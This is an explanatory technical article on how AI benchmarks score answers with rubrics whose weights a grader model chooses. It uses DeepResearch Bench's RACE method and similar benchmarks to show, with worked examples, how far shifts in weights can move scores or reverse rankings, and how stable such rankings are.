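# Consistency of rubric scores when the grader model chooses the weights

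## How does a rubric with grader-chosen weights produce a score?

A rubric lists the qualities a good answer should have, usually with a number beside each one for how much it counts. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, use rubrics when a task has no single right answer, such as writing a market analysis or a survey of a scientific field. Human experts are slow to score these answers. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), collecting human scores for four systems' reports on 50 tasks took 225 hours. Many benchmarks therefore use a language model, called the grader or the judge, to score the answers.

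In some benchmarks, the grader model both marks the answer on each quality and chooses the weights, which are the shares of the total score that go to each quality. This lets the marking scheme fit each new task without an expert having to write it. But it also means that a score can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. If the grader puts most of the weight on depth in one run and on readability in the next, a deep but badly written report loses points even though its text and marks are the same.

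### The weighted sum

Rubrics of this kind usually have two levels. A dimension is a broad quality such as depth or readability. Under each dimension sit several criteria, specific statements against which the grader checks the answer. The grader's decision on one criterion is a verdict, often a number from 0 to 10. Write $W_d$ for the weight of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ for the weight of criterion $k$ within that dimension, and $s_{d,k}$ for the verdict. The total is then

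$$S = \sum_d W_d \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k}$$

The dimension weights sum to one, and so do the criterion weights inside each dimension, so the total is on the same scale as the verdicts.

Suppose a rubric has two dimensions, and the grader gives depth a weight of 0.7 and readability a weight of 0.3. Depth has two criteria, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and a report scores 8 and 6 on them, so its depth score is 7.2. Readability has two equally weighted criteria, on which the report scores 5 and 4, so its readability score is 4.5. The total is 0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 6.39. The first depth criterion accounts for 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the total weight. If the grader chooses the dimension weights again and gives each 0.5, the total falls to 5.85, even though the criterion scores haven't changed.

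### RACE, step by step

DeepResearch Bench tests deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. It contains 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, across 22 fields. It grades the reports with a method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation).

Du and colleagues fixed four dimensions in advance: comprehensiveness, insight (or depth), instruction-following and readability. They did so because a model that writes criteria from scratch can produce criteria that don't fit the assessment's purpose. A model writes everything in the rubric below these four dimensions.

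It begins with the dimension weights. The prompt gives the model the task, without any report, and asks for four decimals that add up to exactly 1.0 and suit that particular task. The prompt also includes worked examples. For a question about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, the example gives insight 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15. RACE makes this request $T$ times and averages the answers:

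$$W_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

Averaging $T$ independent draws divides the random variation by $\sqrt{T}$, so four requests halve it. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias shared by every draw, such as a tendency to stay close to the numbers in the worked examples. Du and colleagues evidently saw that risk, since they prompt the model to learn from the reasoning in the examples and not simply imitate the weights.

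For each dimension, the model then writes a set of criteria for the task, each with an explanation and a weight. The prompt's example is a report on how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities. Under comprehensiveness, "Analysis of Remote Work Trends and Adoption" gets 0.15 and coverage of the effects on offices, shops and industrial space gets 0.20. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, report an average of 25 criteria per task. The averaging over $T$ requests applies only to the four dimension weights, and the model produces the criterion weights together with the criteria.

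Before scoring, a model strips the citations out of the report, because long or complicated citation styles can interfere with grading. The grader then reads the report under test (the target) alongside a reference report on the same task and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference after early trials in which the grader saw one report at a time and tended to mark everything high. They took the reference reports from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research as it stood in April 2025.

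The weighted sum turns these marks into one total for the target and one for the reference, and the final score is the target's share of the two:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A report as good as its reference gets a ratio of 0.5, or 50 on the scale that leaderboards use. The benchmark score is the average of these ratios over all tasks. In the original results, the product that wrote the references scored 48.88, about what one would expect of a system measured against its own earlier work.

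The ratio stays the same if a grader marks both reports 20% lower, because the factor cancels, but it changes if the grader takes two points off both. A target with 8 against a reference with 7 scores 53.3, while 6 against 5 scores 54.5. The ratio also compresses differences between systems. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists its own system at 55.25 and the next best at 54.95. On a task where the reference earns 7, those scores correspond to totals of about 8.64 and 8.54, a gap of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Very small changes in weights or verdicts could therefore change which of two such systems scores higher.

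### Where the official weights come from

It is unclear from the description of RACE whether the grader draws new weights for each evaluation or reuses weights that were drawn once and stored. The two cases need different tests. If the weights are new each time, a system's score depends on which weights the grader happens to draw for that evaluation. If they are stored, every system is scored with the same weights, though chance still affected the original draw.

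The evidence suggests that RACE, as people now run it, is a fixed rubric written by a model. The benchmark's official code, in Ayanami0730's *DeepResearch Bench* repository on GitHub, comes with a folder of evaluation criteria data next to the task prompts. To get a score, a developer adds a file of finished reports and runs the script. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes an official run in which the team kept the benchmark's criteria, reference reports and weights "unchanged", which implies that the weights already existed. Repeating the official evaluation therefore repeats the grading with the same weights and doesn't test whether the model would choose them again.

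Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the official grader after comparing four graders. On 11 May 2026, Ayanami0730 announced a switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. The announcement also covers a new way of cleaning very long reports, but it does not mention new criteria. If the stored weights date from before the switch, one model chose the weights and a different one now grades the reports.

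The maintainers kept scores from the two graders on separate leaderboards during the changeover, but published papers differ in which grader they use. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) reports RACE scores from GPT-5.5, while *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports them from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. Comparing the two papers' scores therefore compares graders as well as systems.

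### Other designs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, let the model decide more of the rubric. They keep four general dimensions much like those of RACE (coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity), and the model adds one to three more for each task. For a comparison of policies across countries, it added "Metric Utility" and "Comparative Synthesis". The prompt rules out dimensions about factual accuracy, which a separate fact-checking system handles. The model then assigns weights to all the dimensions and writes up to ten weighted criteria for each. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro did all of this and also gave the verdicts.

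The total is a weighted sum on a ten-point scale, calculated without a reference report. The formula doesn't correct for how strict a grader is, so changing the grader can shift every score at once. The extra dimensions also take weight away from the general ones. Two rubrics for the same task might therefore differ both in what they measure and in how much each part counts.

AWS sells *Rubric Based Judge*, an evaluation model built on Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite that compares two answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, it writes a flat list of criteria with weights. One example criterion, with a weight of 0.3, checks that a program accepts only positive prices. Some criteria are true-or-false, worth 1 or 0. Others run from 1 to 5, and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1 by computing (score − 1)/4. It then multiplies each criterion's score by its weight, adds up the results for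 each answer, and reports the difference between the two totals. If the first answer totals 0.65 and the second 0.78, the margin is −0.13.

The Nova judge also outputs a direct preference for one answer, and that preference, rather than the weighted scores, is the official verdict. AWS describes the weighted scores as tools for observation. An answer could therefore have the higher weighted score and still lose. This cannot happen in RACE and DeepResearchEval, where the weighted scores are the result.

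In the older practice, people set the weights. Sharma and colleagues had human experts write all 2,593 criteria for their 101 tasks without help from a language model. One expert drafted a task and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked through changes with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. The weights run from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory, and a negative weight penalises a fault. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets all three criteria scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5.

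Other benchmarks use simpler scales. In *LifeSearch* (2026), experts give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. In ResearcherBench, which *Autorubric* (2026) uses as a test case, experienced AI researchers weighted 931 criteria from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

One of Sharma and colleagues' objections to DeepResearch Bench is that it is circular, because a model wrote both the rubrics and the reference reports. The objection has force, since in the original setup Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader that set the weights, a product built on it wrote the references, and that same product was among the systems tested. But the objection concerns the authority of the weights and has little to do with whether the grader would choose the same ones again. A stored set of weights is equally stable whether an expert or a model chose it. Having experts choose the weights gives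 us a reason to think they reflect what matters in the task, though even that depends on whether other experts would have chosen similar ones.

### Three places where variation enters

Two runs of a grader on the same report can differ in their criteria, weights or verdicts. The verdicts can change even when the criteria and weights stay the same. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists as a limitation that "unchanged content can receive different rubric judgments". In RACE, this affects both scores in the ratio, because the grader scores the reference again each time it scores a target.

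When two runs share the same criteria, one can split the change in the total. Let $w_i$ be the full weight of criterion $i$ (its dimension weight times its weight within the dimension), and let a prime stand for the second run. Then

$$S' - S = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\, s_i + \sum_i w'_i\, (s'_i - s_i)$$

The first sum is the part due to weights and the second the part due to verdicts. In the earlier example, if a second run moves the dimension weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 and lowers the depth score from 7.2 to 6.8, the total drops by 0.74, from 6.39 to 5.65. Changing the weights first attributes 0.54 of that drop to the weights and 0.20 to the verdicts. The split depends a little on the order, since changing the verdicts first attributes 0.28 to the verdicts and 0.46 to the weights. Any claim that weights cause a given fraction of the disagreement therefore needs a convention for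 dividing the change.

When the criteria change, the terms no longer pair up and the formula does not apply. Running the grader again on a fixed rubric isolates variation in the verdicts. Regenerating the rubric changes the criteria, weights and verdicts together, so the resulting spread cannot show how much the weights contributed. A direct test of the weights keeps the criteria and verdicts fixed and redraws only the weights. RACE allows this for its dimension weights, which it requests separately. Its criterion weights come in the same response as the criteria, so redrawing them alone would require a new prompt.

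Software settings can also hide variation. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Wang and colleagues generated their dimensions, criteria and weights at a temperature of 0.1 with a fixed random seed, and the standard recipe for the Nova judge sets the temperature to 0. Such settings make a model more likely to repeat its output, but this does not show that it weights criteria consistently, since a small change in the wording of the prompt might still produce different weights.

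### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely a grader's scores match when it grades the same answers again with the same instructions. Agreement between graders is how closely the scores or rankings of different models match. Accuracy is how close the scores are to an outside standard, which in this field is usually the judgment of human experts. A grader that gives every report a 7 is perfectly repeatable but useless. Two graders can also agree because they share a bias, for example toward long reports.

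Du and colleagues tested accuracy mainly with a pairwise agreement rate, the share of report pairs in which the method prefers the same report as the average of three experts. RACE matched the experts on 71.33% of pairs, and on 71.11% with all its weights removed. The experts agreed with one another on 68.44%, so their average is an imprecise standard.

The remaining statistics are common ones, and each is blind to something.

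The standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from their average. It is the natural measure for repeated runs. For example, three runs that give 70, 72 and 74 have a standard deviation of 2.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It ignores a constant difference, so if one grader always scores two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly. It is also unreliable when there are few points. Across the average scores of four systems, RACE correlated with the experts at 0.995, but a bare prompt asking for a score correlated at 0.989. Within individual tasks where the experts were reasonably consistent, the correlations averaged only 0.60 for RACE and 0.40 for the bare prompt.

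Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, so it measures whether two graders put the systems in a similar order.

Kendall's tau also compares the order of two rankings. It is the number of pairs they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, tau is (35 − 1)/36, or 0.94. Spearman's coefficient is 0.98 for the same swap, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

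Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance when their verdicts fall into categories, such as pass and fail. If each grader passes 90% of the criteria, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17.

The intraclass correlation compares the differences between reports with the scatter among graders who score the same report. It approaches 1 when nearly all the variation comes from the reports. In the form that Du and colleagues use, with $k$ raters per report, it is

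$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ is the mean square between reports and $MS_W$ the mean square within them. Unlike Pearson correlation, it falls when one grader is consistently harsher than another. It drops below zero when raters differ over a single report more than the reports differ from each other. This happened with the human experts on 13 of the 50 tasks, which Du and colleagues then left out of their task-level correlations.

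## How far can different weights move a score or reverse a ranking?

If a grader's verdicts on a report stay fixed and only the dimension weights change, from $W_d$ to $W'_d$, the total score changes by $\sum_d (W'_d - W_d)s_d$, where $s_d$ is the report's score on dimension $d$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so any weight one dimension gains must come from the others, which limits how far the total can move.

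### The largest possible change

Let $m$ be the amount of weight that changes hands. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes, because that sum counts each transfer twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. The total changes by $m$ times the difference between the average score of the dimensions that gained weight and the average score of the dimensions that lost it, where larger gains and losses count for more in the averages. That difference cannot exceed the gap between the report's best and worst dimensions, so

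$$|S' - S| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d |W'_d - W_d| \,\big(s_{\max} - s_{\min}\big)$$

In the earlier example, depth scored 7.2, readability scored 4.5, and the weights moved from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the 0.2 of weight transferred by the 2.7-point gap between the scores gives 0.54, which is the change in the total. A transfer always reaches the limit when there are only two dimensions, but it usually falls short when there are four, because some weight moves between dimensions with similar scores.

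Different weights can often move a score only slightly. RACE's sample weights for the question about charging stations (0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15) become equal if 0.15 of the total weight moves from the first two dimensions to the last two. For a report whose dimension scores run from 6 to 8, switching to equal weights can therefore change the overall score by at most 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. The choice of weights matters most for reports with uneven dimension scores, and it makes no difference to a report that scores 7 on every dimension.

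The same reasoning applies to criterion weights inside a dimension, except that the dimension's own weight reduces the effect. If a dimension counts for 0.3 of the total and its criterion scores run from 4 to 9, shifting 0.2 of the weight among its criteria changes the total by at most 0.3 × 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 0.3 points.

### When one system can overtake another

A ranking depends on the differences between systems. Let $g_d$ be system A's score on dimension $d$ minus system B's. A's lead is then

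$$L = \sum_d W_d\, g_d$$

If A scores higher than B on every dimension, A leads under any non-negative weights, because each dimension adds zero or more to its lead and at least one adds a positive amount. B can overtake A only if it scores higher on at least one dimension and that dimension gets enough weight.

With two dimensions the condition is simple. If A leads by $p$ on one and trails by $q$ on the other, B passes A once the weight on the second exceeds $p/(p+q)$. With more dimensions, the bound from before applies to the differences: to erase a lead of $L$, the weights must shift by at least

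$$m = \frac{L}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}}$$

A shift of exactly this size is enough if it moves weight from the dimension where A does best relative to B to the one where A does worst, provided the first dimension has at least that much weight. Rankings are therefore easiest to reverse when the lead is small and the systems have very different strengths.

When a benchmark sets new weights for each task, a system is guaranteed to stay ahead whatever the weights only if it leads on every dimension of every task. Leading on every dimension on average is not enough. Suppose A scores 9 for depth and 5 for readability on one task, and 5 and 9 on another, while B scores 6 on everything. A averages 7 on both dimensions. But if the grader gives readability 0.9 of the weight on the first task and depth 0.9 on the second, A totals 5.4 on each task and loses to B's 6.

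Even that guarantee fails if the weights depend on the report. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on 140 tasks that combine text with images. For part of the score, the grader sees the task and the finished report before it weights readability, insight and structure, so two reports on the same task can get different weights. Suppose one report scores 0.80 for readability and 0.60 for structure, and a second scores 0.75 and 0.55. If the grader weights these dimensions 0.3 and 0.7 for the first report but 0.7 and 0.3 for the second, the totals are 0.66 and 0.69, and the second report wins despite scoring lower on both dimensions. The prompt instructs the grader not to judge quality when setting the weights, but this does not ensure that both reports get the same weights.

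### What RACE's ratio cancels

RACE applies the same weights to the target and the reference. An error in the weights therefore moves both totals, and part of the movement cancels in the ratio. For small changes,

$$\Delta S_{\text{final}} \approx S_{\text{final}}\,(1 - S_{\text{final}})\left(\frac{\Delta S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}} - \frac{\Delta S_{\text{ref}}}{S_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

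A change in weights affects the ratio only through the difference between the percentage changes in the two totals. For example, if the reference scores 8 for depth and 5 for readability, the earlier target report, with 7.2 and 4.5, has 90% of the reference's score on each dimension. The ratio is then 47.4 under any weights, even though the target's total falls from 6.39 to 5.85 when the weights become equal. If the reference instead scores 7 on both dimensions, its total stays at 7, and the same change in weights lowers the ratio from 47.7 to 45.5.

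The ratio therefore protects scores best when the target and the reference have similar strengths and weaknesses. It protects rankings less. On a single task, if the reference keeps the same marks, a higher total gives a higher ratio, so any weights that reverse two targets' totals also reverse their ratios. Over many tasks, the division can change the average order because it compresses some gaps more than others, but it isn't designed to correct the weights.

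### A worked example from DeepResearch Bench

In their original results, Du and colleagues reported scores for sixteen systems on each of four dimensions. The table shows six of these systems, with a simple average of the four scores added in the last column. The scores date from 2025 and serve only as an illustration.

| System | Insight | Comprehensiveness | Readability | Instruction-following | Published total | Equal weights |
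|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.50 | 48.53 | 49.44 | 49.18 | 48.88 | 48.91 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 45.25 | 46.87 | 47.14 | 49.27 | 46.98 | 47.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 37.66 | 38.99 | 41.46 | 45.77 | 40.67 | 40.97 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 35.37 | 37.97 | 44.05 | 46.30 | 40.24 | 40.92 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 36.11 | 37.38 | 44.74 | 45.66 | 40.22 | 40.97 |
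| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | 36.73 | 37.14 | 44.35 | 45.15 | 40.18 | 40.84 |

OpenAI's system beats Gemini's only on instruction-following, by 0.09. It trails by 1.66 on comprehensiveness, 2.30 on readability and 3.25 on insight. To put OpenAI's system ahead, instruction-following would need more than 1.66/(1.66 + 0.09), or about 95%, of the weight, even if all the rest went to comprehensiveness, where the system trails least. If the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, instruction-following would need about 96%. Gemini's system would therefore stay first under any sensible set of weights.

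Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published lead over Sonar Reasoning Pro is 0.45. Claude is ahead by 1.61 on comprehensiveness and 1.55 on insight, about level on instruction-following, and behind by 3.28 on readability. By the formula above, moving 0.45/(1.61 + 3.28), or about nine percentage points, of weight from comprehensiveness to readability erases the lead. Equal weights also erase it, since both systems then score about 40.97, with a difference smaller than the rounding in the published figures.

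Among the 120 pairs formed by all sixteen systems, the same recalculation with equal weights reverses only two besides this near-tie. Grok Deeper Search falls behind Sonar Reasoning Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search falls behind GPT-4o Search Preview. The published scores within each of these two pairs differ by 0.02. A reader who ignored differences of half a point would see almost no change in the ranking.

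These figures are approximate because RACE gives each task its own weights and calculates a ratio for each report before averaging, so average dimension scores cannot exactly reproduce the published totals. The equal-weight column is higher than the published total for every system, which suggests that the grader usually gave more weight to comprehensiveness and insight, where most systems scored lowest. A proper test would recalculate every task's scores from its criterion scores.

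### Why a weight differs from real influence

A dimension with a weight of 0.25 has a quarter of the weight in the formula, but it often doesn't decide a quarter of the ranking, because its effect on the order also depends on how much its scores differ between systems. If every system scores 45 on a dimension, it adds the same amount to every total and doesn't help separate the systems, whatever its weight. A dimension with widely spread scores can decide most of the order.

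*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. It measures each indicator's influence by its squared correlation with the total score, which is the share of the total's variation that a straight line on that indicator accounts for. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation and the other two for 1.6% each, so a lecturer who improves at teaching would barely move in the ranking.

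The dean can fix this by rescaling the indicators so that their variances match, but correlation between indicators can still make their influence on the total unequal. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Teaching and administration then each account for about 66% of the variation in the total, while publications account for about 23%. (The shares overlap, so they can sum to more than 100%.) The shares for teaching and administration are larger because the two indicators tend to rise and fall together.

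The same thing happens in real rankings. In the 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had 10%. Yet Paruolo and colleagues found that a linear fit on the teacher ratio accounted for 19% of the variation in the total, while one on recruiters' opinions accounted for 45%. In most of the six indices they studied, no set of positive weights would have given every indicator its stated importance, because of correlations in the data.

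An older measure, the effective weight, makes the shares sum to one. It is the covariance between a dimension's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total:

$$e_d = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W_d\, s_d,\; S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative and so isn't always a true share. In the DeepResearch Bench results, all four are positive. With equal weights of 25%, the effective weights across the sixteen systems are about 36% for insight, 30% for comprehensiveness, and 17% each for instruction-following and readability. They differ mainly because scores vary more on some dimensions than on others. Insight scores span about 28 points (20.75 to 48.50), while instruction-following scores span only about 14.

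A grader that weights insight and instruction-following equally therefore gives insight about twice as much influence over the ranking. The grader sets the weights from the task alone, before the systems are scored, so it cannot account for this difference.

Correlation also helps keep rankings stable. In these results, systems that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others, so different weights mostly produce the same order. If a grader barely distinguishes the dimensions, almost any weights give the same totals. A ranking might therefore survive a change of weights because the higher-ranked systems are better in every way, or because the dimensions don't measure different things.

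### Measuring how stable a ranking is

Equal weights are only one alternative, so a fuller test is to measure the share of all possible weights that would give the published ranking. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) defines a ranking's stability as this share. For each pair of systems, the boundary $\sum_d W_d g_d = 0$ divides the space of weights in two, with a different system ahead on each side. Together, these boundaries cut the space into regions, each with its own ranking, and the larger a ranking's region, the more stable it is.

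*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) gives an example with three job candidates. Candidate A scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, B scores 99 and 89, and C scores 84 and 94. A trails B by 2 on aptitude and leads by 6 on experience, so B passes A when aptitude gets more than 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of the weight. C passes B when aptitude gets less than 25%. The order A, B, C therefore holds when aptitude gets between 25% and 75% of the weight.

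Exact calculation becomes difficult with more than a few dimensions, so the usual method is sampling. A program draws many random sets of weights, ranks the systems under each set, and counts how often the published ranking appears. Sampling reuses the grader's existing verdicts, so thousands of draws take almost no computation.

However, matching the whole ranking is a strict test. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then drew two million random sets of weights. Only ten sets reproduced the full order, but the same five universities filled the top five places in 69% of the draws, and at least four of them stayed there in 98%. Most of the changes were swaps lower in the ranking.

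They therefore propose general stability, which gives partial credit to similar rankings. If $r_0$ is the published ranking and $r_W$ the ranking under random weights $W$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_W\!\left[e^{-\operatorname{dist}(r_0,\, r_W)}\right]$$

An identical ranking has a distance of zero and gets a credit of 1, and the credit falls towards zero as the distance grows. The user chooses how to measure distance. If any difference counts as infinitely far, the formula gives exact stability. Other measures count only changes of winner, or treat a swap near the top as a larger distance than one near the bottom. With a measure of this last kind, the university ranking scored 0.993, although its exact stability was five in a million.

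The measured stability of a ranking depends heavily on the choice of distance. Across 420 test rankings, exact stability had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28 with three versions that give more weight to the top positions. Benchmark designers should therefore decide in advance which part of the ranking needs to be stable. If the benchmark is meant to name a winner, the stability of first place is what matters. If developers use it to compare two versions of their own system, the stability of that pair's order matters more.

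### Choosing which weights to sample

The answer also depends on how one samples the weights. In the example of the three candidates, the order A, B, C holds for half of the weights if every aptitude weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Chen and Jagadish instead treat the weights as an arrow from the origin and make every angle equally likely, which raises the share to 59%.

A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to one. Its concentration parameter sets how close the draws stay to their average, which here is equal weights. At a concentration of 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, including sets that put nearly all the weight on one dimension. With seven dimensions, each weight then averages 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12. At a concentration of 20, the standard deviation falls to 0.03.

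In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Baweja (2026) applied this method to seven simulated designs for positioning, navigation and timing systems, such as satellite receivers. Each design had scores in seven categories, and Baweja drew 2,000 sets of weights for each of five conditions. In normal operation, where two designs competed closely, the winner changed in 22% of draws. Under jamming and other attacks, where one design was much better than the rest, it changed in about 1%. Over all five conditions, the winner changed in 5.3% of draws when every set of weights was equally likely, and in 0.4% when the draws stayed near equal weights.

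Kendall's tau with the equal-weight ranking averaged 0.90, a high correlation, even though one design ranged from first to fifth place. The average alone would have hidden much of this variation. Baweja recommends reporting the range of ranks that each design can reach.

For one pair of systems, there is sometimes an exact answer. Suppose all sets of weights are equally likely, and the leader trails on only one dimension, by $q$, while it leads by $p_d$ on each of the others. The share of weights that reverse the pair is then

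$$\prod_d \frac{q}{q + p_d}$$

where the product covers the dimensions on which it leads. By this formula and the average scores above, OpenAI Deep Research passes Gemini in about one in 19,000 sets of weights. Sonar Reasoning Pro passes Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 44%. Both leads are in the same published table, and nothing in the totals themselves shows how differently the two depend on the weights.

Uniform draws cover too wide a range of weights for a benchmark whose grader picks them, since a grader is unlikely to put 95% on instruction-following for a research report. Chen and Jagadish let the user limit the draws to an acceptable region. For a grader, the natural choice is the range of weights it produces when asked repeatedly about the same task. Those weights can replace the random draws, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

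A ranking can change even when the weights vary only slightly. Chen and Jagadish ranked 500 universities and kept the weights within 10% of equal, measured as distance in weight space. The top 100 contained exactly the same universities in only 7% of draws of the weights. On average, though, 98 of the original 100 remained, so the change affected only universities near the cut-off.

### What happened when authors varied their weights

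Several research groups have recalculated their own rankings with different weights. People chose the weights in each case, so the results show how sensitive the rankings are to the weights but not how a grader model would vary them.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks 37 language models on how well they stand in for human survey respondents. Equal weights barely changed the order. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the default ranking, and four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The order changed much more when the score used only two of the components, correlation and reliability, which lowered the Spearman correlation with the default to 0.50.

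Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, found a similar pattern among eight models. Their benchmark measures how far a model moves from reporting expert opinion to stating its own view when the prompt asks for one. The score weights first-person wording at 0.20, the density of sentences that take a stance at 0.50, and the overall change in meaning at 0.30, and adds a bonus for consistent positions.

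With equal weights, Kendall's tau with the published ranking was 0.929, which for eight models means that one pair swapped places. Based on the component scores, the pair was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had ranked fifth and sixth with scores of 0.619 and 0.612. The top three, led by DeepSeek-V3.2, stayed in the same order.

Other scoring rules did change that order. Removing the consistency bonus moved Gemma 3 27B above Claude Sonnet 4.6 into second place, and scoring on stance density alone put Gemma first. Liu and Ren concluded that they could not name a winner, because the order depended on the scoring rule and the uncertainty intervals of the top three overlapped. The same four models held the top four places under every composite rule they tried.

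The benchmark also shows that a criterion with a larger weight can have less influence on the score. Change in meaning has a weight of 0.30, but its scaled scores range only from 0.795 to 1.000, so it can separate two models by about 0.06 before the bonus. First-person wording has a weight of 0.20, but its scores vary much more, so it can separate them by about 0.11.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a Korean writing rubric with 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Three human readers scored six student essays and six from each of four language models. The student essays averaged 53.44, and the averages for the four models ranged from 67.67 to 75.94.

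Giving the three dimensions equal weight reversed the order of two models. Llama3.1 had led Solar by 69.44 to 67.67 but now trailed by 72.02 to 72.31. The reversal condition explains this change, since the two were level on content, Solar was better organised, Llama3.1 was better expressed, and equal weights raised organisation from 10% of the total to a third.

The student essays stayed last under every alternative weighting that Park and Han tried. No change to the dimension weights could have moved them out of last place, because they trailed every model on all three dimensions. But changing the weights of the 16 criteria within those dimensions could improve their position. The students had the highest average for creative content, at 4.44 points out of 10 against 1.39 for the models combined. If that criterion's weight rose from 10% to about 44% and the others shrank in proportion, the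 students would match the models' average. A test that varies only the dimension weights can therefore miss reversals that different criterion weights would cause.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* comes closest of these cases to letting the grader choose the weights. Huang and colleagues fixed the weights of its three modules at 20% for report quality, 50% for citations and task fidelity, and 30% for the use of images, but the grader sets some of the weights within the first two modules. When the researchers varied the three fixed weights, the top system and the top tier stayed the same. They do not report how much they varied the weights or how closely the rankings agreed below the top tier.

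This test did not vary the grader's own weights, but the bound from the start of the section gives a rough estimate of how far they could move a score. Gemini Deep Research leads the benchmark with 49.41, and Gemini 3 Pro is second with 44.68. Based on their average dimension scores, if the grader shifted 20 percentage points of weight within each of the two modules, Gemini Deep Research's total could move by up to 2.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by up to 3.1.

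Because the grader weights each report separately, the two systems' scores could move in opposite directions, and the combined change could exceed the lead of 4.73. That would require shifts against the leading system on nearly every task. Random variation would mostly average out over 140 tasks, but a consistent tendency to favour one system's strengths would not.

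## Do graders choose the same weights when asked again?

Moving nine percentage points of weight was enough to erase one system's lead in DeepResearch Bench. How much this matters depends on whether a model's weights typically change by one point or by ten between requests.

### Redrawing a whole rubric

The most direct measurement comes from *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to compare two images made from the same prompt, or two edits of the same picture. For each comparison, the model writes a rubric of three to five dimensions with weights that sum to one, then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each dimension.

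To test whether the rubrics were consistent, Kan and colleagues sampled five for each instruction in MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 comparisons for each of the two tasks. They set the temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.9, which limits each word choice to the most likely candidates that together make up 90% of the probability. For each pair of rubrics, they matched the dimensions by meaning and measured how similar the dimensions were and how much their weights differed.

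Dimension similarity was 0.763 for image generation and 0.800 for editing, and the weight differences were 0.102 and 0.110. Kan and colleagues give no formula for the weight difference. Since they match the dimensions first and the weights lie between 0 and 1, it is presumably the average absolute difference over the set $M$ of matched dimensions:

$$D = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |w_i - w'_j|$$

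On this reading, a dimension's weight typically changes by about ten percentage points from one rubric to the next, for example from 0.30 to 0.40.

These differences seem too large to call small, as Kan and colleagues do. Their training rubrics average 3.9 dimensions for generation and 3.2 for editing, so an average weight is about 0.26 or 0.31, and the typical change is more than a third of that. If all four of RACE's dimension weights moved by 0.10, then 0.20 of the total weight would shift from two dimensions to the other two. The overall score of a report with dimension scores from 6 to 8 could rise or fall by up to 0.4 points.

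However, some of the difference may come from a change in the number of dimensions rather than in their relative importance. If one rubric has three equally weighted dimensions and the next has four, each weight drops from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of 0.08. The test regenerates the whole rubric, so it cannot separate this effect from a real change of emphasis.

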